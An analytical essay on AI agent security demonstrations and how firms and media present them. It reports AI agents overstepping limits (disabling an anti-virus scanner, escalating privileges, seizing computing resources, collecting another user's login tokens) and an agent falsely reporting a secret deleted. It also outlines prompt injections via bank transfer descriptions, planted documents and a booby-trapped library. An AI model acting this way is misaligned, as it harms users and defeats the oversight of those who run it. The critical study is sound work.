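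Calculating a rate would also require deciding what to count. Irregular treats the backup agent's failed attempt to switch off the scanner as offensive behaviour in itself, so counting attempts would give a higher number than counting successful break-ins. Irregular has since been in a dispute over counting, after some models it was testing for AI companies reached real systems on the internet. The firm argued that its customers' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", because they had one underlying cause. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told The Record that a shared cause does not make several events a single incident.

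The missing names matter because models differ and change quickly. The Irish Examiner reports that the agents used models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not which model did what, so readers can't tell whether all of them broke rules or one did so repeatedly. The models may also be old. Login data that Irregular published from the wiki task includes a coded time stamp for 31 August 2025. If the server's clock was right, that run took place half a year before publication, on a model that is now more than a year old. Irregular doesn't explain why it withheld the names, but one possible reason is that the models' makers are its customers. In *Securing the AI Frontier*, an interview on the website of his investor Sequoia Capital, Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav described one model persuading another to stop working and also declined to name them.

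Irregular prints only excerpts from its transcripts, and it shortened at least one excerpt. They are vivid and make it hard to doubt that something like this happened, but they can mislead readers about how it happened. The Lead's three most dramatic orders are examples from "several runs", printed one after another just before the Analyst's reply, so a reader can easily mistake them for one conversation. Complete transcripts would show how many times the Lead had to press the Analyst before it complied.

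Two other reports show what the March report could have contained. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (August 2026) covers test agents that had reached real systems, and says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It also explains that Irregular's usual tests for AI companies involve at least thousands of runs and a baseline model for comparison. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives more detail about the same events. It reports six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, names two of the three models, describes the third as an internal test model, and states what the prompt had told them. Anthropic also promises a lightly redacted transcript and concedes that a differently worded prompt might have changed the outcome. These figures can't be applied to MegaCorp, because the tasks were hacking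 exercises and the count covers break-ins at real organisations.

On this reference's scale, the MegaCorp tests support only "possible". The evidence for that level is reasonably good, although it all comes from Irregular. "Repeatable" would require the missing rate. "Reachable", for an agent that nobody has hijacked, would mean that it breaks rules in the kind of system companies really use, and whether the tests show this is debatable. Irregular admits that it didn't use any publicly available agent's code, but considers its agents ones that a company could reasonably build. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), executives doubted that the cases disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced hacking models, though they still saw lessons in them. That objection is weaker against the MegaCorp tests, because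 MegaCorp at least resembles an ordinary business.

MegaCorp's mistakes are also realistic, since real companies make similar ones all the time. Somebody had left an administrator's password in a folder that the backup agent could read, which Irregular itself calls a common bad practice, and the wiki's programmers had left a secret key in public code. A human intruder could have used either. Irregular nevertheless writes that by conventional standards the company "did everything right", and that no control failed because of poor implementation. The mistakes suggest that part of the remedy is ordinary care with passwords.

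### Cases outside the laboratory

Irregular cites two events from real use to support its tests. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server met a password barrier and found another way to get full control of the machine, according to a Reddit post. In the second case, described in an Anthropic document, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's. The second account deserves more trust, because an AI company has little reason to invent misbehaviour by a model. Neither source reports how often behaviour like that in the MegaCorp test occurs, but both cases make it less likely that such behaviour is only a product of Irregular's laboratory.

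The third case is the most alarming of the three and the least useful as evidence. Lahav told the Irish Examiner that in 2025 he investigated an agent at a California company after it attacked other parts of the network to seize their computing resources, until a system critical to the business collapsed. If this is accurate, it belongs at the top of the scale, because somebody suffered a loss.

But Lahav didn't name the company, and outsiders can't check the story without knowing which model the agent used, what instructions and permissions it had, and what the logs recorded. Nor can they rule out a more ordinary explanation, such as a badly configured program that started too many jobs and left too little capacity for the rest of the network. Victims of security failures often insist on secrecy, so the missing name doesn't suggest that Lahav made the story up. However, he leads a firm whose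 services become more valuable if such cases are common. The account is a reason to look for similar incidents, but it should not count as a confirmed one. It also doesn't strengthen the MegaCorp results, since the report on those tests doesn't mention it.

### The academic study of February 2026

A month before Irregular's report, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) published *Agents of Chaos*, an academic study that the press soon mentioned alongside the report. The study lists Northeastern University first, and researchers from Harvard, Stanford, MIT and several other institutions also contributed, though the Irish Examiner attributed it to academics at Harvard and Stanford. It tested six agents set up with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual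 machine, on which it could run any command, and the researchers gave the agents email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

The researchers succeeded often enough to fill eleven case studies. One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a message. The researcher kept pressing and twice approved a more drastic step. Ash then wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis provided it with the number included.

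Shapira and colleagues give no failure rate either, but they say so openly. They aimed to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one example. They also describe five attempts that failed. One agent refused more than 14 variations of a message that falsely claimed authority, and another refused to forge the sender of an email. Readers still can't calculate a rate from the paper, because the researchers did not document every failed attempt. Several of them had tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

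The study weakly supports Irregular's central claim. In most cases a person deliberately misled or pressed the agent, which resembles MegaCorp's malicious user more than its curious employee. Ash comes closest to the Analyst because it also took an extreme way round an obstacle, but it first asked for permission, though from the wrong person. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how little their agents did on their own. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions, whereas MegaCorp's agents, whose prompts demanded success, kept going. The wording of the prompts could explain this difference, but the two groups also differed in their models and tasks, and technical faults in OpenClaw may explain some of the passivity.

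Readers can examine the academic cases much more closely than Irregular's. Shapira and colleagues named the models and released the full log of the Discord conversations, so readers can see what the researchers said to an agent before it failed.

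## Why do security firms publish attacks, and were such firms right in the past?

Aim, Zenity, Varonis and Irregular are each likely to do more business when companies worry about their AI systems, whereas Shapira and colleagues had nothing to sell. That incentive is a reason to examine what the firms publish more closely, but it doesn't by itself make any of it false.

### What a famous flaw does for a young firm

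Companies that want to protect an AI assistant find it hard to compare security products. If a product raises no alarm for a year, it may have stopped every attack or missed them all, or there may have been none. Established firms can at least point to their customers and their record, which startups lack.

Finding a flaw in a famous product makes up for much of this. It takes skill, and the credential is hard to fake because the product's maker, who would rather there were no flaw, has to confirm it. The startup can then show that credential to customers, investors and larger firms that might buy the company. Often the startup also sells protection against the kind of attack it demonstrated. Breaking Copilot shows only that a team understands attacks, however, and it takes a separate test to show whether the team's product would have stopped this one.

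Aim Security's history fits this description well. The firm was founded in 2022 and avoided publicity until January 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security*. It published EchoLeak on 11 June 2025. On 3 September, Cato Networks (2025), which sells networking and security as a cloud service, announced that it had bought Aim. In the announcement, Cato credits Aim's research team with EchoLeak and says the team "underpins" Aim's product. The announcement also lists what Aim sells, including a monitor for employees' use of assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and an "AI Firewall" for a company's own applications, but does not mention any test of these products against EchoLeak.

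Cato Networks didn't disclose the price it paid for Aim Security. SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to expand AI security capabilities* (2025) gives a reported figure of $350 million, and the research firm Forrester, in *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, gives $300–350 million. Aim had raised $28 million from investors before the sale.

### Why the dates prove little

Aim's researchers found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and waited for Microsoft to fix it before publishing, so the publication date depended largely on Microsoft's repair schedule. The dates don't support the conclusion that Aim published EchoLeak in order to be bought.

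Larger firms were also buying many AI security startups, regardless of what the startups had published. Forrester counts eight purchases in 18 months and puts the total at "upwards of $2.0 billion", though the prices in its table, several of them estimates, add up to more than $2.5 billion. Palo Alto Networks paid $650 million for Protect AI, Check Point about $300 million for Lakera, and SentinelOne about $250 million for Prompt Security. In such a market, a startup that publishes an attack every few months will probably be bought within a few months of publishing one. Forrester says the buyers wanted skilled staff, a quicker start and early customers among large companies, and above all feared being the only big vendor "without an AI security story". Buying a startup that found a famous flaw may help provide that story, but Forrester doesn't mention published flaws as a reason for the purchases.

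A single wrong date can also make it look as though publicity brought in funding. SiliconANGLE places Aim's $18 million funding round in June 2024, about seven months before its researchers found EchoLeak. SecurityWeek places it in June 2025, the month Aim published the attack. At least one of these dates is wrong, and SecurityWeek's date alone could easily lead a reader to think the publicity attracted the money.

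A startup can also find a buyer without publicity. In September 2026, Upwind Security bought Aegis, a nine-month-old startup that was still in stealth and reportedly had no customers or revenue. Market sources cited in Globes' *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis* estimated the price at about $30 million in shares, roughly a tenth of Aim's price. Aim also had a finished product and large customers, so the difference can't simply be attributed to EchoLeak. Measuring what a famous flaw is worth would require comparing firms with similar staff, customers and revenue, some of which had published one and some of which had not.

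The firms' own sales material shows that they use attacks to sell, and it is much better evidence of this than the timing of their publications. Cato used EchoLeak to promote an acquisition, and Zenity announced its attacks in a press release that also gave its conference booth number. These documents don't show that selling was the only purpose, or that anyone altered a finding to help sales.

Zenity's owners may now profit from a sale. On 3 December 2026, F5, an American company that protects and manages network traffic, announced that it would buy Zenity. Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, expects the deal to close in F5's second fiscal quarter of 2027 if regulators approve. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* puts the price higher, at $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. Part of the difference may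 be the extra shares for retaining employees that RTTNews' *F5 To Acquire Zenity For Around $700 Mln; Raises FY27 Revenue Outlook* (2026) lists on top of the $700 million. According to Globes, Michael Bargury, who presented the attacks at Black Hat in 2025, owns a tenth of Zenity and would receive about $100 million in cash.

F5 also uses attacks like those Zenity demonstrates to argue for the purchase. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a calendar invitation that an agent then processes. "No click. No human review," he writes. This is a scenario, and Otto reports no case in which it happened. Anand concludes that F5 can block harmful traffic but doesn't know what each agent is supposed to do, while Zenity knows this but can intervene only where other companies' platforms let it. By this reasoning, customers need both capabilities, and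 F5 will be selling both.

Other buyers are also bringing attack testing and defence into one company. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, whose platform runs more than 100 known attack strategies against AI models and agents. Dreadnode's findings will feed recommendations into CrowdStrike's own protective product, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). Customers benefit because a firm that finds a weakness can quickly build a defence against it. But the people who decide how serious that weakness is also work for the company that sells the defence.

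### The two-cent transfer

Blue41, a small company that grew out of the Belgian university KU Leuven, sells software that monitors the behaviour of AI agents. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Blue41's founders, Vissers and Van hamme (2026), describe a flaw they found at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

The attacker sends the victim two cents and writes instructions into the transfer's description field. When the victim opens the bank's app and asks the assistant to show recent transactions, the assistant passes the records, including the attacker's description, to the language model. In the demonstration, the assistant then showed the customer a fake request, apparently from the bank, to confirm their identity again. Such a message is more convincing than an ordinary fraudulent email because it appears inside the bank's app and can mention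 real transactions. Bunq had filters against injected instructions, but the researchers had worded theirs to resemble ordinary transaction data.

This is good evidence that the attack was possible. Blue41 calls it a "controlled demonstration" and does not say how many attempts it made. To lose money, a customer would still have had to believe the false message and act on it. A user called tvissers (2026) posted the study on the discussion site Hacker News under the title *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, which leaves out that step. A customer who reads that a bank's agent was "compromised" may well imagine that the attacker can move money. The title also gives the price of the attack as €0.01, half the actual amount.

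Blue41's advice also ends by promoting its product, though the advice is reasonable. It recommends that banks pass fewer fields to the assistant, treat everything the assistant retrieves as untrusted, and restrict links and sensitive actions. A bank can do all this without buying anything from Blue41. The last recommendation is to monitor the assistant's behaviour while it runs, which Blue41 presents as its own approach before inviting readers to book an introduction. Its claim that filters alone won't stop such attacks agrees with what David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which sells no such product.

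Security firms often admit the limits of defences in ways that also help sell their products. At Black Hat in August 2026, Ramin Farassat of Menlo Security called agents "quite gullible" while presenting a product that limits what they can do. He also said that no defence against prompt injection would ever be complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prompt injection technology in focus for Menlo Security* (2026). He is very probably right, but his claim also gives customers who accept it a reason to add Menlo's product to whatever filter they already use.

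### What the startup prize certifies

Blue41 announces in a banner on its website that it "wins RSAC Launch Pad", an event for young companies at the RSA Conference, a large security trade fair in San Francisco. According to RSAC, the pitch took place at the 2025 conference, and Blue41 gives the day as 29 April. The Bunq study is dated exactly a year later, so the award is not an endorsement of that research.

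They might also overestimate the prize. Blue41 describes itself as one of three "winning finalists", but only three companies pitch. In an article that the conference paid for, VentureBeat (2026) writes that Launch Pad's judges give feedback "without a winner being declared". Forrester's *The State Of Cybersecurity Innovation* described the 2024 event in the same way, with each judge only saying whether they were "in". Being selected was an achievement, since Blue41 had to stand out among many applicants. But its judges were three venture capitalists, who assess whether a company might succeed rather than whether an attack works.

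The recognition was still useful commercially. Blue41 wrote in *Invited to OpenAI's Security Conference* that the recognition had "amplified interest" in its forthcoming product. In December 2025, Vissers presented Blue41's approach at the Digital Finance Summit, where the jury gave the company another award, according to Blue41 (2025). The Bunq study, published less than five months later, gave Blue41 an example from the financial industry, where it had been seeking customers.

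### Interests on the other side

The maker of a product usually wants the opposite of what the demonstrator wants. Five weeks before Blue41's study was published, the bank Bunq published *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026). Irish consumers in this survey wanted fraud prevention most from AI in banking, and Bunq saw this as an opportunity for its assistant, Finn. An attack that made a bank's assistant deliver a fraudulent message would not have suited that campaign. However, Blue41 doesn't say when it tested the assistant, so the two dates are no evidence that Bunq knew of the flaw when it published the survey.

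Makers also employ people to find flaws, and sometimes buy firms that do this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, a startup that helps large businesses find and fix security problems in AI models, on undisclosed terms. This could make OpenAI's products safer, because the testers will have access that outsiders lack. It also gives Promptfoo's staff less reason to publish an embarrassing flaw in ChatGPT, and perhaps a reason to publish one in a rival's product.

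An organisation can have a stake in a demonstration without selling anything. In 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that argues for stricter AI policy, published an attack on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a malicious program disguised as a security check to a copy of an open-source library, and recommended the check in the library's documentation. When a user asked either agent to test the library's security, the agent ran the malicious program on the user's machine. The agents were in a mode where another AI system approves commands it considers safe, so the user never had to confirm this step. The researchers designed the attack for Claude Code, but it also worked on Codex without changes.

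This result is awkward for companies that sell agents as security reviewers. The AI Now Institute concludes from it that such agents are "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains" and advises against using them for cyber defence or critical infrastructure.

AI Now bases its conclusion on more than the attack. It also argues that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, that no change to the model will fix this, and that people who supervise agents become tired or too trusting. If all this is right, an organisation that cannot tolerate a single break-in, such as a power company, might reasonably refuse to use agents at all. One successful attack is enough to show that the danger exists, and a determined attacker needs only one way in.

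But David C starts from the same weakness in the models and recommends only limiting what an assistant can do. To choose between the two recommendations, a power company would have to know what it loses by giving up agents. Suppose an agent finds 40 dangerous flaws a year that the staff would have missed, and attackers hijack it once in ten years. Whether the company should use it depends on how much damage the hijacked agent can do, and the AI Now Institute's experiment measured neither the benefit nor the damage. The institute tested one altered library and didn't try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the damage, though it points out that sandboxes have had flaws too. Its recommendation may be wise, but it is a judgement about acceptable risk that a single attack can't settle.

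### The case for publishing

The usual defence of publication is that it gets flaws fixed, but the record in this field only partly supports this. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak after a private report, before the public knew about it. Microsoft might have taken longer if Aim had not planned to publish, since a company that expects silence can put off a difficult fix indefinitely. However, publication did not prevent the next flaw, since Varonis's SearchLeak reused one of EchoLeak's tricks a year later.

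A stronger argument for publishing is that buyers learn something they are unlikely to learn from the maker. A bank about to install an assistant can read Blue41's study and ask its supplier whether transfer descriptions reach the language model. Blue41 says it published for this reason, since the problem isn't unique to one bank. That is a good reason, even though the study also advertises the company.

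If researchers kept every flaw private, customers would have only the maker's account, and the maker also has a product to sell. Microsoft and Bunq, for example, would decide alone how much their customers found out.

The more exactly researchers describe an attack, the easier it is for others to check and for criminals to copy. AI Now printed the names of its planted files and the text that misled the agents, while Blue41 described its attack mainly in outline. Blue41's approach is more cautious, but outsiders have to take more on trust.

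### Does a financial motive predict a false claim?

If security firms invented dangers to make money, we would expect product makers to refute their reports repeatedly. We can test this roughly with four demonstrations by firms that sell protection.

| Demonstration | Was the flaw real? | Did the firm overstate its case? | Known attacks by criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Aim, 2025) | Yes, Microsoft confirmed and fixed it | Somewhat, in its broad claims to be first | None |
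| Black Hat session (Zenity, 2025) | Yes for several products, whose makers paid bounties or made repairs | Yes, it called all the attacks zero-click and said that attackers were already at work, without naming a case | None identified |
| CoSnitch (Varonis, 2026) | Yes, Microsoft fixed it | Yes, it wrote of data taken from enterprises, though the flaw was in the personal version of Copilot | None |
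| Bunq's assistant (Blue41, 2026) | Yes, by Blue41's account, which says that the bank helped to check the fix | Somewhat, in the title on Hacker News | None mentioned |

There is good reason to believe each flaw was real, although the evidence on Bunq comes only from Blue41. The publicity in each case also went beyond what the research showed.

Four cases are too few to calculate an error rate, and they are not a fair sample. A firm whose report the maker rejects has little reason to advertise it, so false alarms are probably more common than the table suggests. Microsoft had closed EchoLeak before criminals could read about it, so the absence of attacks in the last column may be partly due to private reporting. That absence doesn't show that the flaw would have stayed harmless if Aim had never looked for it.

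Still, the pattern makes sense, because some false claims are easier to expose than others. If Aim had invented EchoLeak, Microsoft could have examined its own product and said so, and Aim would have lost the reputation that made it worth buying. Zenity's statement about attackers would be harder to refute, because that would require records from a great many companies. A claim to be first is hard to disprove for a similar reason, and few people try. We should therefore expect commercial pressure to distort claims about an attack's frequency, novelty or harm much more often than the claim that it works.

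Researchers with no product to sell can exaggerate too, so readers can't take the lack of a sales motive as a guarantee of restraint. Reddy and Gujral, the academics who studied EchoLeak, referred to results "in our tests" in a paper for which they ran no experiments. AI Now drew advice for national security from an attack on one library. These two examples don't prove that academics and institutes exaggerate as much as companies do.

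It matters more whether someone with the opposite interest can check a firm's claims, as Microsoft could with EchoLeak. No model maker can check Irregular's MegaCorp tests, because Irregular did not say which model did what. The Bunq study has also become harder to check. In a later version, Blue41 replaced the bank's name with "a leading European bank" without giving a reason, so a reader who sees only that version doesn't know which bank to ask.

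## How do demonstrations reach the public, and what do they change?

Irregular's report on the MegaCorp tests is 23 pages long and includes the agents' instructions. Most people who heard about the tests probably read a much shorter account by someone else. The Guardian ran the story as an exclusive on 12 March 2026, and the Irish Examiner reprinted it. The trade press also covered it, for example in TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'*.

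Four more retellings relied heavily on the Guardian's story. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Rogue AI Agents Published Passwords and Disabled Anti-Virus in Controlled Lab Tests* is a one-minute brief, and Rankiteo's *MegaCorp and Unnamed California Company* is an automated entry in a database of security incidents. *X Thread* (2026) is a plan for eleven social media posts, drafted for someone who builds security tools for agents. Daily AI Bites' *WARNING* is the most alarmist of the four. All four are poor sources on AI agents, but they are useful examples of what happens to a claim as it is retold.

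| Text | Wording | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, full report | "in some situations", agents showed "emergent offensive cyber behavior" | (starting point) |
| Irregular, website summary | agents "are autonomously hacking the systems they operate in" | Some test runs became a general statement about agents in use |
| Irish Examiner, headline | "rogue AI agents published passwords and overrode anti-virus software" | The laboratory disappeared |
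| TechRadar, headline | "malicious AI agents can team up to launch cyberattacks" | Agents trying to finish a task became malicious |
| Tech Jacks Solutions | "Academic researchers have documented AI agents actively collaborating" | The security firm disappeared |
| *X Thread* | an agent "taught itself privilege escalation in production" | The simulation became a working business |
| Rankiteo | "Attack threatening the organization's existence" | The fictional company became a victim |
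| Daily AI Bites | agents are "actively conspiring against their human operators" | A test result became a plot |

Irregular strengthened the claim on its own website before journalists did. A reporter who read only the summary there would have had little reason to add the qualifier "in some situations".

The newspaper article is more careful than its headline. It explains that MegaCorp was a model of a company and quotes some of the Lead agent's instructions, but it leaves out that the agents usually refused to post the password. It also prints two of the Lead's most dramatic orders as a single message, joined by an ellipsis, whereas Irregular lists them as separate examples from several runs. TechRadar's article is also more careful than its headline and says that ordinary tasks "can sometimes escalate".

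Tech Jacks Solutions probably credited the tests to academic researchers because it confused two studies covered in the same newspaper article. After describing Irregular's tests, the article quotes the conclusions of *Agents of Chaos*, a university study by Shapira and colleagues. Tech Jacks Solutions, which says it worked from "available excerpts", repeats phrases from that quotation as though they described the MegaCorp tests. Its readers therefore can't know that Irregular, which ran the tests, sells security services.

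Rankiteo's entry has the type "Cyber Attack" and a severity of 100. It lists information about products, staff and customers among the stolen data. The newspaper had reported only that MegaCorp's wiki held such details, and the document the Analyst took was a shareholders' report. The entry's opening does describe the company as simulated, so a careful reader would notice the contradiction, but someone counting the database's attacks by type would not.

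The plan for the X thread includes the note "Publish within 24-48h while story is breaking", and the last post advertises the author's trade. Irregular, which ran the test, lists the story on its news page under the same "rogue AI agents" headline that the Irish Examiner used. A company worried about rogue agents after reading the news may see that headline again when it looks up Irregular.

### From crude injections to hijacked companies

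People who retell a finding can also change what kind of finding it is. Google searched an archive of public web pages for planted instructions and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to influence search results. The researchers examined the text on the pages but did not observe any company's agent obeying it, and they wrote of attempts that, "if successful", would manipulate an AI system.

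AI News (2026) opened its article on the search by stating that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". Google had found evidence that people had planted instructions, many of them harmless, but the article claimed that attacks were succeeding against businesses, which is a different level on the five-level scale. The article then described a hypothetical personnel department whose agent reads a job applicant's website and secretly emails out the staff directory. Google's post contains nothing like this example. AI News also left out Google's judgement that the attempts were unsophisticated.

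Google saw malicious cases increasing and expected them to become more sophisticated, so an alarmed article would have been defensible. But the article didn't need to exaggerate. SecurityWeek covered the same search and listed the pranks and the helpful guidance alongside the malicious attempts.

### Trillions of records

In October 2025, the security company Operant AI announced an attack it called Shadow Escape. It targets assistants that a company has connected to its databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. According to Hackread's *Shadow Escape 0-Click Attack in AI Assistants*, the attacker hides instructions in a harmless-looking document, such as a manual for new staff. When an employee uploads the document, the assistant collects customer records and sends them out. Operant AI calls the attack zero-click, although it requires an employee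 to upload the file.

The headline says that the attack "Puts Trillions of Records at Risk". The figure comes from Operant AI, and its meaning varies from one article to another:

- In CIOL's *Operant AI uncovers ‘Shadow Escape’, a zero-click agentic AI exploit*, trillions of private records "may be at risk".
- In DQ Channels' *Inside Shadow Escape*, they "could be exposed".
- In a passage that Hackread quotes from the researchers, the number of records leaving for the dark web "right now could easily be in the trillions".

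The quoted passage contains the strongest claim, that criminals are already stealing the data. Hackread's article names no victim and gives no method for the estimate. Its headline is milder than the researchers' own words. One trillion records would be more than 120 for every person alive, which is conceivable if each purchase or medical visit counts as a record. But the article's introduction also mentions stealing "trillions of SSNs", and US Social Security numbers have only nine digits, so there can't be more than a billion of them.

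A supporting statistic also changed. CIOL, citing the consultancy McKinsey, reports that nearly 80 per cent of enterprises use "generative or agentic" assistants for critical functions. DQ Channels reports that the same share use "agentic" ones. That would be far more alarming, because the first figure can include the many companies whose chatbots can't take actions.

*New Shadow Escape 0-Click Attack in AI Assistants*, an entry in OffSeq's threat database, rates the danger as medium and reports no known exploitation. This rating is more sober than the headline but deserves no more trust. OffSeq's software generated the entry from a Reddit link to Hackread's story and finished its analysis 15 seconds after adding the link. The entry says the attack may involve voice commands, which Hackread never mentions, and elsewhere gives a suggested severity of "high".

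A response from the makers of the assistants would be better evidence. DQ Channels reports that Operant AI had told OpenAI about the problem and started the process of getting a CVE number. This shows the company used the proper channels, but applying for a number doesn't confirm the problem. In the CIOL announcement, a former head of cybersecurity at NIST praised Operant AI's ability to block such attacks.

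### Several attacks in one story

Journalists can also make demonstrations more alarming by reporting several together. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped four pieces of research from July 2026 under a headline that referred to four successful attacks in ten days and included the sentence "The flaw is the same one."

Her first example is an attack by the firm Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it doesn't check whether the click is real. Another extension in the same browser can therefore fake a click and have Claude read the user's mail. This example fits if "the same flaw" means that an assistant obeys the wrong party, but the cause is a missing check in one program, which a programmer can add. There is no such repair for the weakness that David C described for the UK's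 National Cyber Security Centre, which is that a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data. Readers who remember only "the same flaw" may conclude that nobody can fix any of the four.

### Why demonstrations persuade

Three older theories help to explain why people find such stories convincing, though none of them was made for AI assistants.

In 1988, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished an experiment, whose outcome is open, from a display, which its organisers have rehearsed until they can rely on success. One of his examples was a crash that Britain's electricity board staged for the press and television cameras in 1984. The board drove a train at 100 miles an hour into a flask built for spent nuclear fuel, and the flask held. The board presented the crash to the public as a test, but had prepared it so carefully that it had little doubt about the result.

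Zenity's session at Black Hat was a display in this sense. The presenters knew their attacks worked and did not tell the audience how often the attacks had failed. Someone who watches ChatGPT reveal a password may easily assume that it always does.

Collins's distinction fits Zenity's demonstration badly in one respect, because a single successful attack was enough to show that the attack was possible. A single success is weak evidence of safety, since a flask that survives one crash might break in the next. Collins's warning therefore applies more strongly when a security firm shows its own product blocking an attack, because that display, like the train crash, offers one success as evidence of general protection.

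Also in 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the idea of the social amplification of risk. News of a danger passes through "stations" such as scientists, reporters, public agencies and campaign groups, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. The result depends on how much information there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. The public's response can have effects far from the original event, such as lost sales or new regulations.

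The coverage of Google's search shows two stations treating the same message differently. AI News added a dramatic scene and removed the pranks, while SecurityWeek passed the findings on almost unchanged. The theory invites us to ask whether people fear a danger more than it deserves. Comparing an article with Google's post can show that the wording grew stronger, but it can't answer that question, because nobody has measured the true danger and Google's archive excluded most social media. The theory also explains amplification through people's values and institutions, which a program lacks when it fills in a severity field, as in the entries by OffSeq and Rankiteo.

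Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described availability cascades in 1999. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind, so each public mention makes the danger more believable, which leads to further mentions. Some people join in because they take others' apparent belief as evidence. Others keep their doubts to themselves to avoid seeming careless about safety. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start or feed a cascade "availability entrepreneurs".

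The MegaCorp story has several of these features. The newspaper backed up Irregular's tests with the university study and Dan Lahav's account of an unnamed Californian company. Others then repeated all three together, so one set of tests could look like a wave of independent findings. Someone who plans to post "while story is breaking" is close to being an availability entrepreneur.

A cascade requires doubters to stay silent, and here they didn't. Boran (2026), in *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, mocked the panic over *Agents of Chaos* eight days after the Guardian's story appeared, and nothing suggests that this took much courage. Her title describes the MegaCorp agents poorly, since they followed some of their instructions too well. A cascade also requires people's beliefs to change, which a collection of articles can't show.

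### What the public believes

Many Americans were worried about AI and their data before they could have read about MegaCorp. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, more than two weeks before the Guardian's story. Seventy-one per cent thought increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure. Another 3 per cent expected it to become more secure, 10 per cent expected little difference and 16 per cent were unsure.

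This is good evidence of widespread concern, but we can learn very little from it about demonstrations, because the question was about AI in general. A respondent might have been thinking of companies that train models on private messages, criminals who clone voices, or an ordinary data leak. EchoLeak and Zenity's session were already public by then, but we can't tell from the survey whether the respondents had heard of them.

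No published study appears to have isolated the effect of security demonstrations on public opinion. A fairly cheap experiment could do so. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the "rogue AI agents" headline, Irregular's more careful sentences or an unrelated article, and then ask whether they would let an assistant read their mail. If 60 per cent of the first group refused and 45 per cent of the second, the 15-point difference would be due to the wording. A second interview a month later would show whether the effect had lasted. Without such an experiment, the claims that demonstrations frighten the public and that people ignore them are both plausible but untested.

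Simply comparing surveys from before and after a famous demonstration has become a less useful way to measure its effect on public concern. In the summer of 2026, AI agents carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that the attack lasted several days, data was stolen and the company alerted the FBI. If public concern has risen since February, this attack may well have contributed more than any laboratory test.

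### What institutions did

The effect on institutions is easier to trace because they publish their reasons. In a December 2025 report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers, which can read web pages and act on them for the user. The block could last a while. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, the firm expected that just understanding the risks would take "years, not months".

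Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, which are scenarios rather than counts of harm. They include indirect prompt injection, stolen passwords and the loss of company data to outside AI services. Several involve no attacker, such as an agent booking the wrong flight or an employee having the browser complete mandatory security training. As background, the article also describes one demonstration by SquareX and one by Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. It does not say that Gartner relied on either.

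Advice like this can be sensible even without a count of victims. If a tool saves little work, a company loses little by waiting to adopt it, and Thurrott thought that no AI browser of the time automated tasks well. But he also noted that Microsoft Edge already met Gartner's definition and that Google was adding similar abilities to Chrome. Blocking the browsers that most employees use would disrupt more work than blocking a niche product. Javvad Malik of the security training firm KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans seldom last and that companies should assess each AI service separately.

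OpenAI's reaction is more closely linked to demonstrations. After the company launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the browser's agent (Fortune, 2025). Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned in published research that all AI browsers were vulnerable. On 22 December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

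The order of events doesn't prove that outsiders forced this admission. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes attacks found by the company's own automated testing, which it said it wanted to defend against before criminals used them. Its evidence was therefore mainly a private demonstration. In Google's similar statement of April 2026, Gavish pointed to the growing autonomy of agents and the variety of content they read, and also gave no count of victims.

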